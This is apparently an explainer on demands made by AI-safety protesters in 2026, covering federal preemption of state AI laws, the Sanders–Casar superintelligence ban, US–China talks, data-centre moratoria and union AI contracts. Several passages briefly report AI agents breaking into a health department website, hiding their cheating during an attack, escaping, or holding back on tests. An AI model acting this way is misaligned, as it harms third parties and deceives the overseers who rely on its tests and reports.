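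Supporters of state AI laws have won before. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Trump then issued an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband funding. Alan Butler, head of the privacy group EPIC, argues that a president cannot cancel state laws alone, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The administration has also lobbied state politicians directly. Fiefia's bill died in the Utah Senate after the White House told the chamber's Republican leader that the bill was "unfixable".

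On 4 June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan released a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have imposed a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* (2026). On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states objected. Two days later more than 130 groups, including the service workers' union SEIU, Public Citizen and the Center for Biological Diversity, sent congressional leaders a letter asking them to reject the draft, according to Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026).

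The groups wrote that states were the only governments in the country enforcing protections against AI harms. They also denied that companies faced a patchwork of conflicting rules, saying that states had deliberately made their few regulatory laws similar. For frontier models this is mostly right, since California, New York and Illinois share computing and revenue thresholds. But Levi and colleagues call the laws a patchwork, and a developer has 15 days to report an incident in California but 72 hours in Illinois. Schruers argues that such differences are especially hard on small businesses. That may be true of AI laws in general, but most of the duties in these three states' laws apply only to companies earning over $500 million.

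The next version, the FRONTIER Act, narrowed the preemption to new state duties on developers for audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. States could keep their rules on children's safety and on how businesses use AI. This gave many of the 130 groups much of what they wanted, but it did less for protesters worried about extinction, because the clause was aimed at laws like SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, according to Trahan's office.

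On 19 November Trahan published a revised summary with "floor preemption", under which stronger state laws would survive. Suppose Congress gave developers ten days to report an incident. Illinois could keep its 72-hour deadline, but California's 15-day deadline would be replaced. It would be harder to compare a shorter deadline in one state with a broader definition of an incident in another, and somebody would have to decide which was more protective.

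By 29 November Trahan had not released the full text of the revised bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the July version as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hopes the House will pass the bill before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass it by then, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority. Fiefia and Butler both doubted on 1 December that a comprehensive law would pass within a year.

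The letter probably helped, but we can't separate its effect from those of the state lawmakers and the November elections. In comments published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser, a policy advocate who had criticised the June draft, said the sponsors narrowed it after "substantial engagement and feedback".

"No preemption" is easy to check, since a member of Congress either votes for the clause or doesn't. But it could lead protesters to oppose a federal law stronger than any state law. In July the lawyer Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its preemption would make it do more harm than good. He wanted Congress to fix it. Protesters who agree could demand that any federal law leave stronger state laws in place, which is close to what Trahan now proposes.

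### Letting citizens or a city decide

Some protesters ask for a different way of making decisions rather than a particular rule. Pull the Plug, which helped organise the London march in February 2026, wants legally binding citizens' assemblies on AI. Organisers of such an assembly choose members by lottery so that they resemble the wider population in traits such as age, sex and region. The members hear from experts and campaigners, discuss the question over several weekends and vote on recommendations. After the London march, protesters held what PauseAI called a "citizens' assembly-style gathering", but they weren't a random sample of the public.

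A government can ignore an assembly's results, so Pull the Plug wants them to be binding. In 2019 France's president, Emmanuel Macron, promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate assembly "without filter", then rejected or weakened many of them. Ireland had more success by putting an assembly's recommendation on abortion to a referendum, which passed in 2018. In Britain, Parliament could pass a law committing ministers to act on an assembly's decisions, but a later Parliament could repeal it.

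People who can't agree on a pause might still agree to let an assembly decide. But they would have to accept its answer, and an assembly might prefer labelling rules to any limit on training. An assembly would also take months, so a group that thinks superintelligence is close might not want to wait.

Africanews reported that marchers in San Francisco in September demanded that the city declare a local AI emergency. That demand would be much quicker to grant. In December 2021, then-mayor London Breed declared an emergency over drug overdoses in the Tenderloin district, which let the city skip some of its usual rules and quickly open a centre for drug users.

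It's much less clear what the city would do after declaring an AI emergency. Most frontier training happens in data centres elsewhere, and SB 53 overrides new local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Illinois also reserves regulation of frontier models for the state. A declaration might still draw attention, and the city could use it to prepare for cyberattacks on its hospitals or water supply. The demand would be stronger if protesters named a step like that.

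### Do companies support these laws because they are weak?

Large AI companies have backed several of these laws. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly before Newsom signed it (Axios, *Newsom signs major California AI bill*, 2025). Meta called the law "a positive step" afterwards (KQED, *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 813 and AB 1405 (Gizmodo, *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California*).

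It's more plausible that big companies like these laws because they change little than because smaller rivals can't afford to comply, since those rivals are exempt from the most expensive duties. Anthropic said SB 53 makes official what many developers already do voluntarily, and McNerney's office called SB 813 a "voluntary flexible framework". A company can point to such a law when protesters ask for a stronger one, or it can ask Congress to adopt that law as the limit for every state.

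Even a law that only repeats current practice makes it harder for companies to abandon that practice. Under the Illinois law, Anthropic could still have dropped its promise to pause, but it would have had to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. A weak law also provides an agency with staff, information and a legal role, and legislators can add to its powers later. Cooley (2026) describes SB 315 as a move from transparency to verification. Illinois modeled its law on California's from the year before and added audits. The FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill, would add licensed verifiers and emergency orders. This is fast progress for legislation.

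Lawmakers can also weaken AI laws after passing them. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and xAI and the Justice Department sued to stop it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that EPIC said removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The Illinois audits don't begin until 2028, so their opponents have more than a year to seek similar changes.

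## Should protesters demand a ban on superintelligence or a treaty?

A ban on superintelligence would prohibit AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks. By itself, it would let OpenAI go on training larger models for years as long as none reached that level, whereas a training pause would stop it from training its next model, even a harmless one. A treaty could contain either measure, but it would bind several countries at once, so none of them would have to stop alone.

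A ban on superintelligence may appeal to people who like the AI they already use, since it could allow current development to continue. For the same reason, a company could endorse a ban without changing its plans for the year.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had published the 2023 pause letter, released a much shorter text called the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" and sets two conditions for lifting it:

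- "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably";
- "strong public buy-in".

Both conditions have to hold, so the public could keep the prohibition in place even after scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe. But the statement doesn't specify who would decide whether either condition had been met. If 60% of voters approved, a company might call that strong buy-in and a campaigner might not. The statement also doesn't name a target or set a deadline.

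This vagueness probably made the statement easier to sign. More than 71,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from left and right. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. Thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that in the institute's own polling, 64% of people agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo. But it is easy to agree with a statement in a poll, so these figures can't show how many people would support a law that sent AI developers to prison.

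The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* objects to superintelligence but not to AI tools that could help people solve pressing problems. By March 2026, a draft Senate bill on data centres from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) had quoted it. Six months later, Sanders proposed his own ban.

### What the Sanders–Casar bill would do

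Sanders announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 with Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill combines three demands that people often treat as one, as Landes points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*.

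| Demand | What the bill would do | When it would end |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence | Only if Congress repealed it |
| Pause | Stop the training, modification and fine-tuning of advanced AI, and the release of unreleased systems | When a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set safety rules |
| Regulator | Require a charter for each company, a plan before development and approval before release | No end date |

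Unlike the Statement on Superintelligence, the bill has no conditions for lifting the ban. If scientists and the public both came to want superintelligence, Congress would have to pass another law.

The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, narrowed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. On 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covered any system able to "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". OpenAI released Astra the same day, and the company's president said the model might qualify as AGI. A prosecutor could have argued that the bill's wording already made Astra illegal. The definition in the 23 September press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only an AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains".

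The newer definition is narrower, but the press release doesn't specify which humans a system has to beat. A model could outperform a typical adult at most tasks and still lose to an expert at every one. The Future of Life Institute set a much higher standard when it described AI that outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

A system would also count as superintelligence if it could destroy or disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the federal government. Inspectors can't test that directly, but they could measure a model's skill at hacking or designing viruses, then estimate what it could do with those skills.

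The bill also covers "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include a system's ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify its own functions. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a ban on systems with these characteristics, while Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026) calls self-modification a warning sign to watch for. The difference matters most for deception, because a strict ban on systems that can deceive people might cover models that companies already have. OpenAI's agents, for example, tried to hide their cheating during the Hugging Face attack.

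The pause would start at once and apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, which was PauseAI's old threshold. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the head of the new department would adjust the threshold every year. People could keep using existing chatbots. But if companies can't modify or fine-tune covered systems during the pause, they may be unable to fix safety faults by retraining, unless the law makes an exception.

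The department could order a company to disable a dangerous system or disconnect it from the internet, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. People who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* defines as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve. These penalties would be much harder for a rich company to ignore than the fines in the state laws.

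The Senate and House versions of the bill, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, are still in committee. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed it, but Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first. Landes reports that Democrats won both chambers in November. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original sponsors, wants her party to take up the ban, the pause and regulation on its first day in power. But if Trump vetoed the bill, its supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him.

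### A pause until a regulator is ready

Protesters could ask for the bill's pause without its ban. On 15 September Sanders told the Pro-Human Assembly, a Washington conference organised by the Future of Life Institute, that advanced AI development should stop until a new federal regulator was "up and running" with clear rules and a process for reviewing models (Common Dreams, 2026).

This ending condition is much easier to meet than PauseAI's. Sanders wants to wait only until a government department exists and has written its rules, while PauseAI wants to wait until developers know how to build powerful AI safely. People who think advanced AI could be safe under proper supervision can support Sanders's condition, and the companies would have a strong reason to help set up the department quickly.

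They would also have a reason to lobby for short, weak rules, because any rules that met the bill's requirements would end the pause. The "fully staffed" condition is also hard to meet, since government departments nearly always have vacancies. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or try to end it by filling them with people who would approve almost anything. Protesters could reduce both risks by demanding that Congress specify which posts must be filled and which safety tests the rules must include.

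To justify the pause, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* cited earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop if their technology became too dangerous. It claimed that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to keep their promises. This claim was too strong, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both briefly paused some of their training in August.

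### How can a law ban something that doesn't exist yet?

Developers learn what a model can do mainly by training and testing it. If a law bans superintelligence and the only test is whether a finished model is superintelligent, inspectors will discover a violation too late to prevent it. A useful ban needs a test that inspectors can apply before training ends.

| Test | What it catches | What it misses |
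|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Very large training runs, before they start | Models trained with more efficient methods, and abilities added later |
| Measured capability | Powerful models, however developers trained them | Abilities that the tests don't cover or that a model hides |
| A forbidden activity, such as fully automated AI research | A possible fast route to superintelligence, before any model gets there | Superintelligence that human researchers build themselves |

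**Computing power** is the easiest criterion to check in advance, but a fixed threshold becomes outdated as algorithms improve. The right threshold for a ban on superintelligence is also unclear, because nobody knows how much computing power superintelligence would take. Suppose a government prohibits training runs above 10^27 operations. If superintelligence needs 10^29, the law also blocks many models that are far from superintelligent. If it needs only 10^26, a developer can build it legally.

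**Measured capability** is closer to what the ban is about. Developers can save copies of a model during training and test each one. They would need to stop well before the prohibited level, though, because a model can improve between tests. If the limit is 100 points on some scale and models gain up to 15 points between tests, training has to stop once a model scores 85.

Someone also has to decide what to measure. Suppose a regulator takes "most domains" to mean 11 out of 20. A company could train a model to beat humans in ten and deliberately leave it weak in an eleventh, then improve that ability later with relatively little extra training. A model might also perform worse in a test than in ordinary use, either because the testers didn't give it the right tools or because it recognised the test and held back.

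A law can use computing power to decide which models need testing. A 2025 bill from Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, takes a similar approach. It defines advanced AI by how developers trained it and would have the Department of Energy test it for dangerous behaviour. Companies that refused testing would pay at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. A computing threshold would spare inspectors from testing every small model, but they would still miss a dangerous one below it.

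Banning an activity doesn't require anyone to predict a model's abilities. For example, a law could prohibit companies from letting AI systems design and train their successors without human direction. Many researchers worry that this could produce superintelligence quickly, because each generation of AI could build a better one faster than people could examine it. A government could apply the rule today to models of any size.

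It is hard to decide when research is fully automated. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's internal code, but people still supervise the research. If the law only required a person to approve each experiment, one employee could approve hundreds a day without understanding any of them. Inspectors would have to examine how the company made its decisions, which would require the kind of access that Anthropic has given METR.

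Casar said that the bill would halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". As he describes it, the bill is stricter than a ban on automated AI research, because a company would break the law by owning a model that could do such research, even if it never used the model that way.

The activity is probably the easiest of the three for protesters to explain and to demand of a company right away. A complete law would need the other two as well, since human researchers could also build superintelligence.

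### What should the United States and China agree to?

Campaigners and sympathetic politicians want different things from the US and Chinese governments. In September, Stop the AI Race's organisers asked for a global treaty to limit the capabilities of advanced AI and enforce safety standards, Africanews reported. Fournes wants a treaty to pause development. Sanders wants Trump and Xi to agree on limits that include a ban on superintelligence. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, has called for "basic inspections and safety standards".

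Khanna's demand is the most modest, but the others depend on part of it. Neither government is likely to stop its own companies for long unless inspectors can check that the other has done the same. The two governments would also have to agree on a test for whether a system is forbidden and on what happens to a country that cheats.

Sanders compares such a treaty to the nuclear arms agreement between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. Their 1987 treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles and let each side's inspectors watch the other destroy them. It shows that rivals who distrust each other can still make a deal. Because superintelligence does not exist, inspectors could not count it the way they counted missiles. They would have to look for preparations to build it, such as a very large training run or a laboratory where AI does all the research.

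A formal treaty would also need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate. A president could make a less formal agreement alone, but the next president could withdraw from it just as easily.

After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the US government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for the two countries to discuss AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The two governments agreed to talk and to warn each other about incidents, which is far short of limiting training or admitting inspectors.

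Trump told the United Nations that week that he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" makes it sound fake, and that the United States intended to stay ahead in it. In the same speech he rejected any "globalist scheme to control AI", according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*, so the American name doesn't mean that Washington is considering a ban. His use of the word also makes things harder for protesters, because someone who has picked it up from him could take "ban superintelligence" to mean a ban on all AI.

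The incident channel could still be useful. In June an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian health department website, and the public learned of it only in September. If an escaped American agent did the same to a Chinese ministry, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack unless Washington could quickly explain what had happened. Protesters who want more from the talks could ask both governments to put a shared test for dangerous AI on the agenda of the next meeting. This is a small step, but the meeting already has a date, and a treaty would need such a test anyway.

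### Are these demands too distant to win?

The current US government opposes nearly all of this. Trump has called the risks of AI a "hoax", and one of his executive orders rules out mandatory licences for new models. Even some allies are cautious. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, wants an "enforceable, verifiable" deal with China, but told Roll Call that a "more measured approach" than the Sanders–Casar bill was needed. A campaign for a treaty could take years to get a result, while a campaign for one company's overdue safety report might succeed within weeks.

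Supporters can reply that a shared ban removes the usual reason for refusing, which is the fear of falling behind. In February 2026 Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders' office in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. He has since called a pause undesirable as well as infeasible, so other countries' participation may not be enough to persuade him. But a ban on superintelligence would restrict Anthropic less than a pause, since the company could keep improving its models until they reached the prohibited level.

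This reply works better for a treaty than for the Sanders–Casar bill. The bill would treat OpenAI and Anthropic alike, but it couldn't stop a company in China. Casar acknowledges that people in the technology industry have raised this problem, but argues that American rules would show Beijing that the United States was serious about a deal. He also thinks the rules would slow Chinese developers, who benefit from American technology, and that export controls could slow them further.

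He may be right, but the effect would have to be large. Suppose the new department took 18 months to get ready, and American companies started with a 12-month lead. Chinese developers would overtake them during the pause unless their progress slowed to two-thirds of its usual speed or less. With a six-month lead, it would have to slow to one-third or less.

A country gives up much less at first under the ban on superintelligence, because it loses nothing to its rivals until its own companies could have built the forbidden system. Governments have accepted this kind of limit before. In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, which neither had yet done. But nobody expected to profit from those weapons, whereas AI companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars. A ban will also become harder to win as these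 companies get closer to building superintelligence, so campaigners who want one have good reason to ask early.

As a compromise, protesters could ask Congress to ban superintelligence now and to start the pause only when China accepts the same terms. This would answer the complaint that America was stopping alone, but it would let China decide when the pause began.

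## What do demands about data centres and jobs achieve?

AI companies train their models in data centres, which are buildings full of computers, and also run finished models there for customers. A limit on new data centres affects both, unlike a training pause. Most residents who oppose a data centre talk about electricity bills, water, noise or land. Their demands could still slow frontier development, because a company can't train a large model without somewhere to put its chips.

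Planners usually measure a data centre by the power it draws. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, a 50-megawatt site can run around 36,000 chips. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, the site would take under 12 weeks to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in the California, New York and Illinois safety laws.

### Who can refuse a data centre?

| Demand | Who can grant it | Example from 2026 |
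|---|---|---|
| Refuse one site | A city or county council, or the developer | New Brunswick, New Jersey, ruled out a data centre in February |
| Local or state moratorium | A council, a state legislature or a governor | New York paused permits for large data centres for up to a year |
| National moratorium | Congress | A bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez has not passed |
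| Conditions on power, water and cost | Councils, utility regulators and legislatures | A House committee voted 52 to 0 to make large data centres pay for their own grid upgrades |

A data centre usually needs zoning approval, environmental permits and a grid connection, whereas a training run needs no advance approval. Residents can therefore stop a data centre by persuading one official body to withhold permission, without getting a new law passed. Local councillors also have to answer to the people who live nearby. In New Brunswick, less than two weeks after a data centre project became public, more than 300 people came to a meeting in a room for 80, and the council voted unanimously to remove data centres from the plan for the site, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026).

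Residents have the most power early in a project. Uptime Institute's *UII UPDATE 472* (2026) found that cancellations typically happen while developers are still buying land or seeking zoning approval. Lenders add to the pressure. According to Dagens PS's *Motståndet mot datacenter växer*, American banks now look more closely at local support and permits before they finance a data centre.

Even a rich company may prefer to give in. Amazon paid $427 million for a former university campus in Loudoun County, Virginia, and planned four data centre buildings there. In October it agreed never to build data centres there and to give the county 25 acres and $5 million for housing, according to Freedom Bunker's *Data Center Alley Goes Dark* (2026). The county already gets roughly 39% of its budget from about 233 data centre buildings, so it could afford to forgo the revenue from some new ones.

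Local opposition doesn't always work. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, but construction began weeks later (Fortune, 2026). In Hood County, Texas, commissioners rejected a moratorium after a state senator told them they had no authority to impose one and threatened legal action (KBIA, *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials*, 2026). Campaigners should find out who has the legal power to block a data centre before they choose whom to pressure.

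### Moratoria in the states and Congress

Jefferson Public Radio counts more than 300 cities, towns and counties that have imposed bans or moratoria on data centres. States have found this harder. *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers* (Casper, 2026) reports that Maine's legislature passed an 18-month moratorium on large data centres, but that Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April.

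On 14 July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered the first statewide moratorium, which stops state environmental permits for data centres that would use more than 50 megawatts, with exceptions for hospitals, research centres and education, according to WXXI News' *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* (2026). Applications that the state had already judged complete can also go ahead. According to the Office of Governor Kathy Hochul's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, the pause lasts up to a year and ends when officials finish environmental standards for new data centres, so its end doesn't depend on whether AI is safe.

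New York's legislature had already passed a stricter bill, with a 20-megawatt threshold. The bill would also make data centres buy increasing shares of renewable electricity, invest in the places that host them and meet labour standards during construction. Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* that on 2 December the bill had not yet reached Hochul and supporters were rallying for her to sign it. She has until the end of the year to decide.

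The national bill, Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, goes much further. It would stop the construction and upgrading of sites used to develop or run AI "at scale", and of sites above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling that AI chips need. Because the bill covers upgrades, a company couldn't get round it by filling an old building with better chips, but training in existing data centres could continue.

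Congress could end this moratorium only by passing laws that meet a list of conditions and then explicitly lifting it. The laws would have to prevent AI from displacing workers and require the government to approve AI products before release. They would also have to stop new data centres from raising anyone's electricity bill or harming the environment, and let nearby communities reject them. A government could set up product reviews in a few years, but it could hardly guarantee that AI displaces nobody, so the list, read strictly, would make the moratorium close to permanent.

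In March, Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders, AOC Introduce Bill to Pause Data Center Growth* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to advance. Its prospects have improved a little since Democrats won both chambers in November. The Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists nine cosponsors, including Representative Jim McGovern, the senior Democrat on the Rules Committee, which controls how bills reach the House floor. The sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill in January, and Trump could still veto it.

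### What Texas paused

Texas, which had courted AI companies, paused approvals for data centres twice in 2026. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott told regulators to audit every data centre seeking a connection to the state's main grid, and to stop approving connections until they had finished. ERCOT, which operates that grid, stopped approving power for data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more. On 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing data centre permits.

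The orders left large gaps. Abbott's August directive might not apply to projects that generate all their own power on site, or to those in about 50 counties outside ERCOT's region, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026). The September order covered environmental permits, which a gas-powered site would still need. But within days the agency had mailed preliminary approvals for three gas projects meant to supply data centres, according to a report by two campaign groups cited in Kern's *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (2026). Abbott's office denied that the agency had approved any permits.

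The environmental agency resumed normal reviews on 16 November. The first permit after that appears to have gone to SpaceX, for a $24 billion project. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted the grid pause, although many people took the resumed permitting to mean that the whole freeze was over. ERCOT's reports are due on 10 December. Abbott lost his seat in November to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised an immediate moratorium until legislators pass stricter rules, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. She takes office on 19 January.

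Most of the 1,800 projects in ERCOT's queue were never likely to be built. When ERCOT sorted the queue in September, it put only 204 projects, totalling 66.4 gigawatts, in its top tier. News reports often described the pause as stopping all 1,800, which totalled 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record demand.

The pause did get companies to answer regulators' questions. Before it, regulators asked 377 data centre firms about their water and power use, and only 28 replied, according to Jacobs, in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects to scrutinize power*. Once companies had to answer to get a grid connection, ERCOT received responses from 93% of 465 projects, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. A protest group that wants information from a company could likewise ask officials to withhold a permit until the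 company provides it.

### How many projects have opponents stopped?

Several organisations track data centres facing local opposition, but their figures are hard to combine. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counts delays as well as refusals. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) gives the same group's count for the following quarter. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports a count of stopped projects by the research firm Relae, and Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) summarises one by Heatmap Pro.

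| Months of 2026 | What the tracker counted | Projects | Planned investment | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion | Data Center Watch |
| April to June | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion | Tom's Hardware |
| July to September | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion | McLaren |
| July to September | Cancelled | Not given | about $130 billion | Random Lengths News |

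One tracker's estimate of lost investment was twice another's for the same summer. Both relied on incomplete figures, because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned spending. Jefferson Public Radio wrote that towns "stopped" $130 billion of construction in the first quarter, but some of those projects were only delayed.

Heatmap's total for projects cancelled in the first nine months is at least $260 billion. This can't be compared directly with the more than $800 billion that technology companies expect to spend on data centres and AI this year, because developers would have spent the money for a cancelled project over several years. Some of the projects might also have failed without protests, for lack of power or customers.

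According to Heatmap's data, about half of the data centre projects that met local opposition this year were cancelled. Protests outside AI companies have succeeded far less often. But moving a data centre to the next county can give local residents what they wanted without achieving the aim of people who want to slow AI.

### From a refused permit to a weaker model

A refused permit slows frontier development only if several other things go right for the protesters:

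- the developer fails to build the same capacity elsewhere in time;
- the AI company that would have used it can't rent enough computing power from someone else;
- the company then cuts back on training, rather than on the computing it uses to serve customers;
- better algorithms don't make up for the loss.

The easiest response for a developer refused at one site is to **build at another**. Developers often apply in several places at once, and Texas now makes them disclose duplicate requests within the state. A developer that has applied at three sites and means to build at one can lose two without losing any capacity. WXXI News' *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026) reports that Tech:NYC, a trade group, warned that New York's pause would send investment to other states. The group has an interest in saying so, but such a shift is also the problem for anyone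 hoping to slow AI. Moving gets harder as more places refuse. Broadband Breakfast's *Maine Set to Become First State to Halt New AI Data Centers* (2026) quotes Tracey Hyatt Bosman, who helps companies choose sites, as saying that proposed local restrictions "do limit where we are looking".

**Moving a project to another country** takes longer, but other countries could absorb very large projects. Opposition is growing abroad too. Denmark has passed a law that could put data centres last in line for electricity, and officials in Seoul announced that proposed sites would need the consent of most residents within 200 metres, according to The News International's *Data centre backlash hits $42bn of Europe projects*. Yet in June, Seoul made AI data centres one of its three main investment priorities. Sanders's bill would address moves abroad by banning exports of AI computing hardware to countries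 without comparable laws, which a town council has no power to do.

**Private power** lets a data centre avoid a pause on grid connections. Kern found that the Texas projects going ahead tend to have their own power. For example, one Microsoft data centre has a Chevron plant that doesn't use the grid. These plants often burn gas, so a campaign over electricity bills can lead to more local pollution.

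There seems to be no published estimate of how much local opposition has slowed frontier training, but the power demand of cancelled projects gives a rough idea. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reports that projects cancelled in 2025 because of local opposition would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts. Dagens PS reports that Goldman Sachs expects American data centres' demand to rise from 31 gigawatts in 2025 to 66 in 2027, or about 1.5 gigawatts a month. If nobody had replaced the cancelled projects, the loss would equal about three months of growth. The real delay was probably shorter, because some developers will have built elsewhere. Cancellations have risen a lot in 2026, so this year's effect could be larger.

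The effect on frontier models would be even smaller if companies cut the power they use to serve customers and not the power they use for training. Suppose a company expected 1,000 megawatts, planned to use 300 for training, and lost 200 to refused permits. It could still use 300 for training and serve its customers with 500 instead of 700. A company that thought it was in a race might well do this, though it would lose revenue that pays for the next model.

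A national limit on data centres would be much harder to escape than a local one. It would also avoid part of the hardware overhang that worries critics of a training ban, because companies couldn't build up spare data centres while the limit lasted.

Conditions on data centres' power and water use slow AI the least. A one-gigawatt data centre running all year would use about $700 million of electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. If its buildings and chips cost $40 billion and lasted five years, they would cost $8 billion a year, so doubling the electricity price would add only about 8% to the total annual cost. Charging the company that much more could save residents a lot of money, but the company would probably still build.

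### What workers have won

Developers often promise a town jobs in return for a permit. Oracle's representatives have said that a huge AI campus in Abilene, Texas, will provide 1,000 long-term jobs, while the Texas Tribune put the number needed to run it at about 100, according to Kern. Many more workers worry about how the models run in such data centres will affect the jobs they already have.

The Writers Guild of America, the union of American film and television writers, made AI one of its demands in a 148-day strike in 2023. The studios at first offered only yearly meetings to discuss new technology. The contract that ended the strike set these rules:

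- AI-generated text doesn't count as literary material, so a studio can't use it to take away a writer's credit;
- a studio can't force a writer to use AI, though a writer may choose to if the studio agrees;
- a studio must tell a writer when material it hands over includes AI-generated text.

The guild kept the right to argue that training models with its members' scripts was unlawful, but it did not win a ban on the practice.

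Later that year, actors in the same industry won terms requiring studios to get their consent and pay them before using digital replicas of them. In 2025, after a strike of nearly a year, video game performers won similar rules. They also won the right to suspend consent for new material from their replicas during a future strike, so that companies can't use the replicas to break it.

Such a contract is easier to enforce than a public promise because it names the employer that has to comply, and the workers it protects can see every day whether the employer does. If the employer breaks the contract, the union can take the case to an arbitrator, whose decision is binding. In 2025 an arbitrator ruled that the news company Politico had violated its contract with its journalists' union by introducing AI tools without the required notice and human oversight. When Anthropic dropped its promise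 to pause, nobody had a contract they could enforce through arbitration. An employer also can't change a union contract on its own. When the contract expires, the employer has to negotiate again, and workers may strike if talks fail.

But these contracts cover few people, because only about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union. The writers' contract also binds studios and places no duty on OpenAI or Google, which develop models that studios might use.

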